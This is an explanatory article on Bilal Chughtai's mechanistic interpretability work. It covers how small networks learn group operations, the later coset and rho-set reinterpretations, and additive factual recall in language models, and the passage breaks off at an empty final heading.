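# Bilal Chughtai's research and views on mechanistic interpretability

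## How small networks learn group operations: the 2023 paper

Bilal Chughtai researches mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained neural network's weights and activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input) to find out what algorithm the network runs. He studied mathematics at Cambridge from 2017 to 2021, then worked as a software engineer at the Met Office, Britain's weather service. He came into AI safety research through MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established mentors. His mentor was Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to the MATS profile *Neel Nanda*. When Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, he was at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Also in January 2025, he wrote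 in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025) that he was about to join the safety team of one of the companies building the most advanced models. His profile at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Bilal Chughtai*, lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind.

Chughtai's project at MATS became the paper *A Toy Model of Universality*. In it, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of finite groups, worked out an algorithm that seemed to explain how the networks did it, and then asked whether every network arrived at the same solution.

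### Features, circuits and universality

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on image-recognition networks. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's head, that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a task. Universality is the conjecture that analogous features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in several image networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, but had not compared networks systematically.

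The conjecture matters a lot for research strategy because small models are much easier to analyze than large ones. If universality holds, what researchers learn from small models carries over to the models people use. If it fails, they would do better to build automated tools and apply them directly to large models. Olah and colleagues compared the second case to a biology in which every species had cells with different organelles, where biologists might study a few important species and give up on cells in general.

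Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality conjecture. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, there are underlying principles to discover, but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Earlier comparisons had mostly relied on statistical similarity between two networks' activations, which leaves it unclear whether the networks share a feature or merely have correlated ones. Group composition allowed a better test because it supplies a whole family of related tasks, and because the team found, to their surprise, that they could write down every solution of the relevant kind in advance and check which ones a network had learned.

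### Groups, irreps and characters

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, there must be an identity element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. For example, the numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, where 2 + 4 gives 1 because the count wraps round after 4. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S5. Combining two elements of S5 means doing one rearrangement after the other, and the order matters. The networks' task was to take two elements a and b and output their combination, ab.

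A representation turns the group operation into multiplication of matrices, which are square grids of numbers. It assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For addition modulo 5, one representation assigns each number x the matrix that rotates the plane by 72x degrees. Adding numbers then corresponds to adding angles, and five rotations of 72 degrees return the plane to its starting position.

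Some representations are smaller ones placed side by side. Those that can't be split into smaller ones are called irreducible representations, or irreps, and every representation of a finite group is a combination of them. S5 has six irreps besides the trivial one, which sends every element to the number 1. The simplest of the six, "sign", is one-dimensional and sends a rearrangement to +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and to −1 if an odd number does. The "standard" irrep uses 4×4 matrices. It comes from the 5×5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates, after removing the direction in which all five coordinates are equal, which shuffling doesn't change. A second four-dimensional irrep is the standard one multiplied by the sign. The other three have dimensions 5, 5 and 6.

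The character of a representation at an element g is the trace of ρ(g), the sum of the entries on its diagonal. For a representation by d×d matrices, the character is never larger than d, and it equals d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. (Applying a group element repeatedly eventually returns to the start, so the d eigenvalues of its matrix all lie on the unit circle, and they can add up to d only if each is 1.) A character can therefore be used to test whether an element is the identity, and the proposed algorithm relies on this.

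### The algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues named it group composition via representations, or GCR. For a given irrep ρ it has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. This is the character of abc⁻¹.

When c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity and the score takes its largest possible value. If the irrep gives every element its own matrix, as the standard irrep does, every other candidate scores lower. The sign irrep cannot identify the right answer on its own, because all 60 rearrangements of the right parity get the top score.

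To compute 2 + 4 modulo 5, the algorithm turns the inputs into rotations by 144 and 288 degrees. Their product is a rotation by 432 degrees, which is the same as 72. To score a candidate c, the algorithm rotates back by 72c degrees and takes the trace, which is 2cos(2π(6 − c)/5). The group has a second irrep of the same kind, which rotates at twice the frequency, or 144 degrees per step.

| Candidate c | Score, frequency 1 | Score, frequency 2 | Sum |
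|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |

One frequency is enough to pick out c = 1, but 0 and 2 score fairly close behind. Adding the second frequency widens the gap from 1.38 to 5, because both frequencies give the right answer their highest score but score the wrong answers differently. The wider gap matters much more in a bigger group. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 2 and the nearest wrong one about 1.997, so a network using only one frequency would need very large weights to tell them apart.

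Nanda, Chan and three co-authors had already found this calculation in a network trained on addition modulo 113, though they described it in terms of trigonometry. In their account, the network converted its inputs into sines and cosines of ωa and ωb, where ω is one of a handful of frequencies. It then used trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of ω(a + b), and produced outputs proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)). The sines and cosines of the inputs are the entries of the rotation matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), those of the sum are the entries of ρ(ab), and the output is the character up to a factor of two. Their algorithm is therefore GCR on a cyclic group, with each frequency corresponding to an irrep.

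Joe Benton and Sam Marks noticed the connection to representation theory in a conversation at a party. Marks contributed the core idea of GCR, and Nanda developed the complete version and supervised the project. Chughtai led the project, wrote the code, ran all the experiments, reverse-engineered the networks and wrote the paper. Chan helped frame the results and edit the text.

### Inside the main network

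Most of the detailed evidence comes from one network trained on S5. Two look-up tables, the embeddings, turn a and b into lists of numbers. A layer of 128 neurons combines them. Each neuron adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. An output matrix, the unembedding, then produces 120 logits, the scores for each possible output before they are turned into probabilities. Chughtai trained the network on 40% of the group's multiplication table and tested it on the rest.

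Like the networks in Nanda's earlier work, this one showed grokking. It memorised the training examples early, then much later and quite suddenly began to get unseen examples right. Measurements inside the network showed that the general solution formed gradually before this jump, which came only once training had removed the memorised solution.

GCR predicts that the logits are sums of characters, which one can check from the network's outputs alone. The logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the character of the standard irrep, 0.509 with that of the sign irrep and zero with the rest. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the shares of variance they explain add, and these two together explain 84.8% of the variance of the logits. Keeping only those two characters reduced the network's loss (its error on the test examples) by 70%.

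But 84.8% was high for this design. In the other three networks of the same design that Chughtai trained on S5 for a later comparison, the characters explain only 39%, 59% and 60% of logit variance. The authors attribute the shortfall to the ReLUs, which can only approximate multiplication and so add stray terms to the outputs. That is plausible, and the ablations in the main network are consistent with it. Still, leaving about half of the variance in those three networks unexplained somewhat weakens a claim to understand the whole algorithm.

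The embeddings are a cleaner match. Each used 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, one for the single entry of the sign matrix and 16 for the entries of the 4×4 standard matrix. Sign accounts for about 7% of the variance of the input embeddings and standard for the other 93%. The same two irreps account for 94% of the unembedding.

The neurons also divide cleanly by irrep. Seven deal only with the sign irrep, 119 only with the standard irrep, and the remaining two never fire. Chughtai and his coauthors could follow the sign neurons' whole calculation by hand. Let s and t be the signs of a and b, each +1 or −1. One pair of neurons computes ReLU(s + t) and ReLU(−s − t), so one of them fires whenever the signs agree. Another pair computes ReLU(s − t) and ReLU(t − s), so one of them fires whenever the signs differ. The output weights add the first pair and subtract the second, which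 gives 2st, twice the product of the signs. Four neurons are enough for this calculation, and other networks often used exactly four.

The paper explains the 119 standard neurons less fully than the sign neurons. About 77% of the standard neurons' variance reflects ρ(a) or ρ(b) separately, and only 11.3% reflects the product ρ(ab) that GCR needs. Chughtai and his coauthors could recover the product matrices from the activations almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. They did not show step by step how the neurons multiply two 4×4 matrices, and said only that they expected something similar to the sign case. Later papers disputing that the networks run GCR examine this step closely.

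The evidence that the product terms matter, however they arise, comes from ablation, which means removing part of a network's weights or activations to see whether performance depends on it. The intact network had a loss of 2.38×10⁻⁶. Removing the standard ρ(ab) terms from the neurons raised it to 7.55, well above the loss of about 4.8 that a network would get by guessing uniformly among 120 answers. Removing the sign terms raised it only to 0.0009, as expected, since the sign irrep can only tell odd from even. Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms, which made up most of the neurons' activity, changed nothing. Replacing the neurons' activations with the exact entries of ρ(ab) reduced the loss by 70%, which would be hard to explain if the network were not using something very close to those matrices.

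### Same algorithm, different irreps

To test universality, Chughtai automated the analysis and ran it on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S5, the rearrangements of six objects (S6), and the even rearrangements of five objects (A5). For each group, he trained the simple network described above and a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models, each from four random seeds, which determine the starting weights. He also trained 50 more of the simple networks on S5.

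The networks showed signs of GCR in every group and both architectures. A limited set of irreps explained more than 90% of the variance in the embeddings and unembeddings, on average over the seeds, and deleting the product terms for those irreps made performance much worse. Varying the S5 network from 32 to 256 neurons did not change the algorithm, as long as the network learned to generalise. Keeping only the product terms gave mixed results. On S5 the loss fell in every network, and on S6 it fell or stayed about the same. On A5 it fell in six of the eight networks but rose in two transformers, from about 1.3×10⁻⁷ to more than 10⁻³. On the cyclic groups it rose in most networks. For one transformer trained on addition modulo 118, it rose from 1.6×10⁻⁷ to about 1, which is still much better than guessing.

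The choice of irreps differed between runs. On S5, two of the four simple networks learned only the sign and standard irreps, a third also learned one of the five-dimensional irreps, and the fourth learned four irreps. Two of the S5 transformers used the standard irrep and two used its product with the sign irrep. Over the 50 extra runs, sign and standard were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. The number of irreps also varied with architecture. On addition modulo 113, the simple networks learned between 10 and 15 frequencies, with none common to all four, while the transformers learned only three or four despite having more parameters.

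The modular addition results are weaker evidence against strong universality than they look. Modulo a prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so the task favours none of them, and which ones a network learns must depend on chance differences in its starting weights. The irreps of S5, however, really are different from one another, so a believer in strong universality could reasonably have expected training to settle on the best ones every time.

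Chughtai and his co-authors guessed that networks would tend to learn simple irreps, and that simple would mean low-dimensional. For S5, they expected no irreps above four dimensions, the smallest size that can solve the task alone. But networks commonly learned five-dimensional irreps as well. They also learned the standard irrep more often than its twin, although the two have the same dimension and the twin performs better for a given total size of weights. Dimension didn't determine the order of learning either. Networks usually learned the one-dimensional sign irrep first on S5, but one A5 network learned irreps of five, three, four and three dimensions, in that order. The researchers acknowledge a trend towards lower dimensions and suggest that a better measure of complexity might predict more. Larger irreps can perform better for the same total size of weights, so it isn't obvious which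 irreps should count as simple for a network.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence was compelling for weak universality and against strong universality. Every network learned the same algorithm, but studying one network would not reveal which version another had learned. Their main S5 network used only two of the six available irreps, so someone who studied only that network would not have learned about the other four. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reaches much the same conclusion about the field as a whole. Similar features and circuits recur across models, which supports weak universality. The case for strong universality relies mostly on measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

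Olah and colleagues had imagined that, if the strongest form of universality were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that held across models. Chughtai and colleagues thought a weaker version was still possible, a table listing the features available for a task even if each network used only some of them. The irreps of a group form such a table, but mathematicians had worked them out long before anyone trained a network on group operations, and no theory gives a similar list for writing English or recognising faces. Researchers would have to build those tables by studying many models, which Chughtai and colleagues had not tried on anything larger than their toy networks. They proposed starting with MultiBERTs, a set of language models that differ in their random seeds, and checking whether a circuit already known from another language model, GPT-2 small,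 appears in all of them.

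## Later studies of the same networks: cosets, vector sets and proofs

The 2023 paper did not show how the neurons of its S5 network multiply two 4×4 matrices, and Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the neurons don't do this. The team trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and 100 similar ones on S6, and found an algorithm that works by ruling out wrong answers. They thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project, and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back".

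### Sorting permutations into cosets

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. The 24 rearrangements of five objects that leave object 5 in place 5 are a subgroup of S5, since doing one after another still leaves object 5 where it was. Following each of them with a swap of places 1 and 5 gives the 24 rearrangements that put object 5 in place 1. This second set is a coset of the subgroup, the set obtained by multiplying every element of the subgroup by one fixed element, here the swap. The subgroup has five cosets, one for each place where object 5 can end up, and each of the 120 rearrangements is in exactly one of them.

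The cosets can depend on which side one multiplies on. For the subgroup that leaves object 1 in place 1, if the fixed rearrangement is done before the subgroup's elements instead of after them, each coset contains all the rearrangements that put a particular object in place 1.

The even rearrangements also form a subgroup, with two cosets, the evens and the odds. For this subgroup, the cosets of the two inputs determine the coset of their product. This isn't true of the subgroups that fix one object, so the networks sort the two inputs into cosets in different ways and combine the results.

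Stander and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised neuron that tests whether ab puts object 5 in place 1. Here b acts first. If b moves object 5 to place j, and a then moves the contents of place j to place 1, the answer is yes. The neuron receives one number from each input:

| Place j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a, if it moves the contents of place j to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
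| From b, if it moves object 5 to place j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The neuron adds the two numbers and applies a ReLU. When both inputs involve the same place, the numbers cancel and the neuron outputs zero. Suppose instead that b moves object 5 to place 4, while a fills place 1 from place 2. The sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron fires, which guarantees that ab doesn't put object 5 in place 1. With places 2 and 4 exchanged, the sum is −4 and the ReLU outputs zero. A zero output therefore doesn't prove that ab puts object 5 in place 1, and the network needs a second neuron with opposite signs to detect the cases the first one misses.

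When either neuron fires, the output weights lower the scores of the 24 candidates that put object 5 in place 1, relative to the rest. There are 25 object-place pairs. Any wrong candidate puts at least one object somewhere that ab doesn't, so a network with neurons for all 25 pairs penalises every candidate except ab. The trained networks also had circuits of this kind based on other subgroups, and many of them combined several.

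### The case against matrix multiplication

The team first noticed the pattern when they plotted one neuron's inputs and saw only a few distinct values. S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, few enough to test every neuron against every subgroup. For each pair, they computed the ratio of the variation within cosets to the neuron's overall variation. Over 99.2% of the neurons in the S5 and S6 networks showed some concentration on cosets, and for most of these the ratio was below one in a million. Deleting the neurons that showed none reduced accuracy in only two of the 128 S5 networks, to 99% and 98%.

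Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks store or multiply irrep matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign irrep. They did confirm that the weights concentrate on particular irreps and that the logits correlate with characters, but counting cosets produces the same correlation.

To see why, suppose a network scores each candidate c by the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place, which is the number that abc⁻¹ leaves fixed. The 5×5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates as abc⁻¹ shuffles the objects has a 1 on its diagonal for each fixed object, so its trace equals the count. Removing the constant direction leaves the standard irrep and lowers the trace by 1, so the count is always the character of the standard irrep plus 1. If c differs from ab by a single swap, for example, they agree on three objects and the character is 2. A network could match the character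 perfectly without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version for other subgroups that meet certain conditions.

Much the same is true of the finding that one can read ρ(ab) from the neurons. A perfect set of 25 tests would amount to the shuffling matrix of ab, which contains the standard irrep. So although Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices very accurately, this doesn't show that the network computed them by matrix multiplication.

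Two further results seemed to favour cosets. When Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which makes each neuron respond to both positive and negative sums, the average loss on S5 fell from 1.97×10⁻⁶ to 3.69×10⁻¹³. They had expected an improvement, and nothing in GCR implied one. They also found that the output weights of neurons that test for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons that use the same type of subgroup but different cosets, even though these neurons often share an irrep.

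However, Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron used only one irrep, even though a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several.

### Vectors that the group permutes

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The standard irrep of S5 acts on four-dimensional space, where five points can all be the same distance apart, like the four corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. Each matrix of the irrep permutes these points just as the corresponding element of S5 permutes five objects. Wu and colleagues call a finite set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes in this way a ρ-set.

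In their account, each neuron has two vectors from the set, u and v, along with a direction w that all neurons in the circuit share. Up to scaling, its activation and its output weight for a candidate c are

activation = ReLU(w·ρ(a⁻¹)u − w·ρ(b)v)

output weight = −u·ρ(c)v

Here b moves v to the corner ρ(b)v, and a moves the corner ρ(a⁻¹)u to u. If ρ(b)v and ρ(a⁻¹)u are the same corner, ab moves v to u and the neuron does not fire. If the neuron fires, it most heavily penalises the candidates that move v to u. In the table's idealised neuron, for example, the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the positions of the five corners along w.

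Both earlier observations follow from this form. Each input to the neuron is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a) or ρ(b), so it involves only one irrep. It also depends only on where one corner goes, or where it came from, so it is constant on each coset. Wu and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any function on the group that uses a single irrep and is constant on cosets must have this form.

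In the new account, neurons work together in circuits, and a complete circuit covers every ordered pair of vectors in the set with equal total weight. The score of c then depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c is the right answer, so the right answer outscores the others by the same margin for every pair of inputs. For the standard irrep, they proved that the right answer gets the highest score for any direction w.

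Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right that irreps organise the weights, but wrong about how these networks use them, at least where the ρ-set account holds. That account may also explain why characters explained only part of the logits in their S5 networks. The score from a ρ-set circuit depends on w and is generally not a pure character. For a standard-irrep circuit with the evenly spaced values in the table, the character accounts for about 53% of the variance in the scores. The terms that looked like stray products of imperfect multiplication may be part of the algorithm.

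Counting neurons also explains why the 2023 networks learned the standard irrep more often than its four-dimensional twin. The standard irrep needs 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair. The twin multiplies the matrices of odd rearrangements by −1, which sends corners to their opposites, so its smallest ρ-set has 10 vectors and a complete circuit needs 100 of the network's 128 neurons. One of the five-dimensional irreps needs 6 vectors, or 36 neurons, so it is less surprising that networks often learned it. The six-dimensional irrep, which networks never learned, needs 20 vectors and 400 neurons. Ranking the irreps by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often the 2023 networks learned them.

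### Turning an explanation into a proof

Two teams had studied the same small networks and published incompatible explanations, each with experiments to support it. Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test. One can always establish a network's accuracy on S5 by running it on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. If researchers really understand the network, they should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation. The method, which Wu and colleagues took from earlier work on another small task, has four steps:

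1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this error. The real network must get all of them right.

This proves a lower bound on accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, because step 3 checks the idealised network against the real weights. With ρ-sets, step 2 takes a single run, since the margin is the same for every pair. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

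The ρ-set explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5. For roughly half, the bound was 0%, although the networks' true accuracy averaged 100%. Many of these failures occurred because the neurons did not share one direction w or because some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average bound was 91.7%. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network because the possible error was always larger than the margin. Wu and colleagues obtained no useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

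A good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad one is weaker evidence against it, because a crude translation of the explanation into a checking program can give a bad bound even when the explanation is sound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program for cosets may have been too pessimistic. The running times exclude the search for the vectors, which they repeated several times per network, keeping the best result. For networks this small, the method is a useful test of understanding but saves no work overall.

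They also showed that the interventions by Stander and colleagues were weaker evidence than they had seemed. They repeated them on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and the identity, so the networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The results nevertheless went the same way:

| Intervention | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, modulo 53 |
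|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two input embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss modulo 53, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain that ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and that in a complete ρ-set circuit the x terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Switching to |x| therefore roughly doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident. Doubling the scores roughly squares a very small loss, so cosets aren't needed to explain even the large fall on S5.

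An intervention can refute an explanation that predicts the wrong result, but a correct prediction is strong evidence only if rival explanations predict something different. The ablations in the 2023 paper don't meet this condition either, because deleting the ρ(ab) terms should damage any network whose answer depends on them, whether or not it computes them by multiplying matrices.

### Universality after GCR

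Chughtai and colleagues had argued for weak universality, claiming that every network ran GCR with its own choice of irreps. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) took the coset results as refuting the claim that GCR is universal, and proposed a replacement.

If a neuron's response to a number is a wave of frequency 11, then modulo 66 the wave repeats every six numbers. The neuron therefore responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset. Modulo 67 there are no such cosets, but the neuron still responds almost equally to numbers six apart. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that are close together in this sense an approximate coset. In their algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and a handful of frequencies together identify the answer.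 This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. Approximate cosets also exist modulo 53, where exact cosets don't help.

McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in simple networks and transformers with one to four layers, including networks that earlier researchers had thought used different algorithms. Networks that fit the pattern can still do quite different calculations, and their frequencies are still chosen by chance, so this is still weak universality, with a different shared principle. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the pattern extends to every group, but their experiments covered only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues for permutations.

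Two papers from 2026 approach the question through training. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues studied networks that combine a sequence of k elements, where k = 2 is the task from 2023. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a two-layer network learns irreps one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. If each element has its own input slot, an irrep with real d×d matrices gets a priority of 1/d^((k−1)/2). For two elements, the relative difference between a four-dimensional irrep (0.50) and a five-dimensional one (0.45) is small. For five elements, it is larger (0.063 against 0.040).

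Marchetti and colleagues say that this establishes "a form of *strong universality*" from the 2023 paper, by which they mean the guess that networks learn lower-dimensional irreps first. Their formula does explain why this trend was hard to see with only two inputs. But strong universality requires networks to end up with the same features and circuits, and a preferred order of learning doesn't guarantee that. The formula also gives the standard irrep and its twin the same priority, so it can't explain why the 2023 networks preferred one of them. The number of neurons each irrep needs is a better explanation.

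In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training on the two-input task drives each neuron, with probability one, towards a single irrep, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. The neuron's matrix of coefficients for that irrep also ends up with rank one, so the neuron measures ρ(a) using just one pair of vectors. Wu and colleagues had observed this form in trained networks. For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, He and colleagues also showed that each neuron almost surely ends up with the irrep that is strongest in it at the start. With random starting weights, every irrep except the trivial one is equally likely. This fits the variation between seeds that Chughtai and colleagues saw in modular addition.

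These theorems concern simpler networks than those from 2023. For two inputs, both papers analyse neurons that apply a quadratic function instead of a ReLU. Both train on the full multiplication table, so they don't explain how a network trained on 40% of the table gets the rest right. Both also rely on a small initial scale. Marchetti and colleagues let the starting weights shrink towards zero, and He and colleagues keep the outputs small enough to approximate the loss. Marchetti and colleagues also assume that a neuron doesn't switch to another irrep once it has begun to learn one.

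The quadratic function matters most for GCR because it makes multiplication easy, since (x + y)² contains the product 2xy. In Marchetti and colleagues' analysis, when each element has its own input slot, the neurons for an irrep can end up computing its character exactly, as GCR predicts. Their guarantee requires 768 neurons for a four-dimensional irrep, six times as many as the main S5 network had in total. GCR may therefore describe wide quadratic networks better than the ReLU networks for which Chughtai and colleagues proposed it.

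## Factual recall in language models and the limits of studying activations

After the group networks, Chughtai turned to language models. These are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads these lists and adds to them. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its MLP layer, a block of neurons like the one in the group networks, processes each token separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final token's residual stream into logits for the next token. This step is linear apart from a rescaling, so the logits are a sum of contributions from all the heads and MLP layers, and researchers can calculate each one separately.

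### Adding up partly right answers

Take the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Earlier studies had found that MLP layers in the first part of a model load many facts about the Colosseum into the residual stream at the end of its name. This happens before the model has processed the question, since a token can receive information only from the tokens before it. One of those studies proposed that later attention heads then extract just the fact the question asks for. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that most components are less selective. Each raises the logits of a partly right set of answers, and the right answer wins because it belongs to all the sets. They identified four kinds of contribution:

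- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and add facts about it, such as Italy and Rome. They do this more or less regardless of the question. For Michael Jordan, a subject head adds "basketball" even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads read from "country of" and raise many countries at once, in much the same proportions for every subject.
- Mixed heads read from both places and do both jobs.
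- MLP layers at the final token also raise many countries, without favouring the right one.

The logits in this table are invented to show how the sum works:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 7 | 3 | 4 |

If these were the only three candidates, the subject heads alone would leave Italy tied with Rome, and the relation heads alone would leave it tied with Spain. The mixed heads alone would give Italy a probability of 58%. The sum gives it 94%, because probabilities grow exponentially with the logits, so a lead of three or four makes the other candidates unlikely. In the real model, Italy came first, Albania second and Rome third, so wrong answers of both kinds were still near the top.

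Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif. The contributions must differ in kind, so adding up copies of the same component does not count. For example, to test whether a number is divisible by 6, a model could add one point if it is divisible by 2, add another if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5, which leaves only multiples of 6 above zero. The frequencies in the modular addition networks combine similarly. The team speculated that models tend to use such sums because several shallow circuits need fewer sequential steps than one exact circuit.

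### Where a head gets its answer

To separate the two halves of a mixed head, Chughtai extended the standard way of measuring a head's effect on the logits. A head's output at the final token is a weighted sum over all the tokens it reads from. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the contribution of source token k to the logits is

a(k) · x(k) · W_V · W_O · W_U

where a(k) is the attention the head pays to token k, x(k) is the normalised residual stream there, W_V and W_O are the head's own weights, and W_U is the unembedding. Adding this up over the subject's tokens and over the relation's tokens gives two separate scores. For the Colosseum prompt, one head in layer 23 added 1.257 to the logit for Italy, of which 0.960 came from the subject and 0.304 from the relation (the few remaining tokens made a slightly negative contribution). Measured as a whole, it would have looked like a single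 mechanism.

The team classed a head as a subject head for a given relation if the subject's tokens contributed, on average, more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation's tokens did. Relation heads were the reverse, and heads in between were classed as mixed. They acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

Most of the evidence comes from one model, Pythia-2.8b, and 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as the sport a person plays or the capital of a country. The team kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions, and it usually came first. Across the dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures exclude several components that lowered that logit. The team found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the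 larger Pythia-6.9b.

They also removed each group's direct effect on the logits. On the country prompts, this raised the loss by 207% to 710%, depending on the group. But removing the subject heads' direct effect raised it by only 17% on the sports prompts, and removing the relation heads' direct effect raised it by 11% on prompts about nutrients. All four mechanisms exist, but the answer to a given question may depend very little on one of them.

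In Pythia-6.9b, the categories were less distinct. One relation head favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham while reading only from the relation's tokens. When the team blocked those tokens from receiving information from the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Earlier heads had already copied facts about the player onto the words "plays the sport of". So the method shows which tokens a head reads from, but not where the information originally came from. This difference probably matters more in larger models and longer prompts.

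The circuit also suggests a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. Training on "A is B" strengthens the loading of facts at A and the heads that extract B from those facts, but neither helps the model get from B to A. Chughtai and his coauthors describe the evidence for this explanation as indirect.

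Chughtai proposed the four mechanisms and did most of the experiments and writing. Alan Cooney led the work on mixed heads, and Nanda suggested the topic and advised.

### What later studies changed

Later work has complicated the first stage, in which the model loads facts about the subject. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied this stage in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they passed Merkel's name through a few chosen layers and fed the layers between them activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. They considered the chosen layers sufficient if the model still answered "German".

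Most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent ones. The paths skipped at least one layer for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. For about 80% of facts in both models, a second and longer set of layers also worked, though it isn't clear that the models normally use these backups. In about 44% of the Llama cases, the model needed representations of the subject from earlier layers as well as the finished one. That doesn't fit a neat sequence in which the model first loads the facts and then extracts one. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

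The location of factual recall also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places it in the MLP layers of Llama models but in the early attention layers of Qwen models, and neither the number of heads nor the type of attention explains the difference.

These results don't contradict the additive account of the second stage, but they don't test it directly. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from that account and uses each head's contribution from each token to identify the relation in a prompt. It finds that a relation's specificity predicts how concentrated its signal is in individual heads. The percentages for the four mechanisms still come from Pythia-2.8b, a small model by current standards.

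### Scoring a circuit

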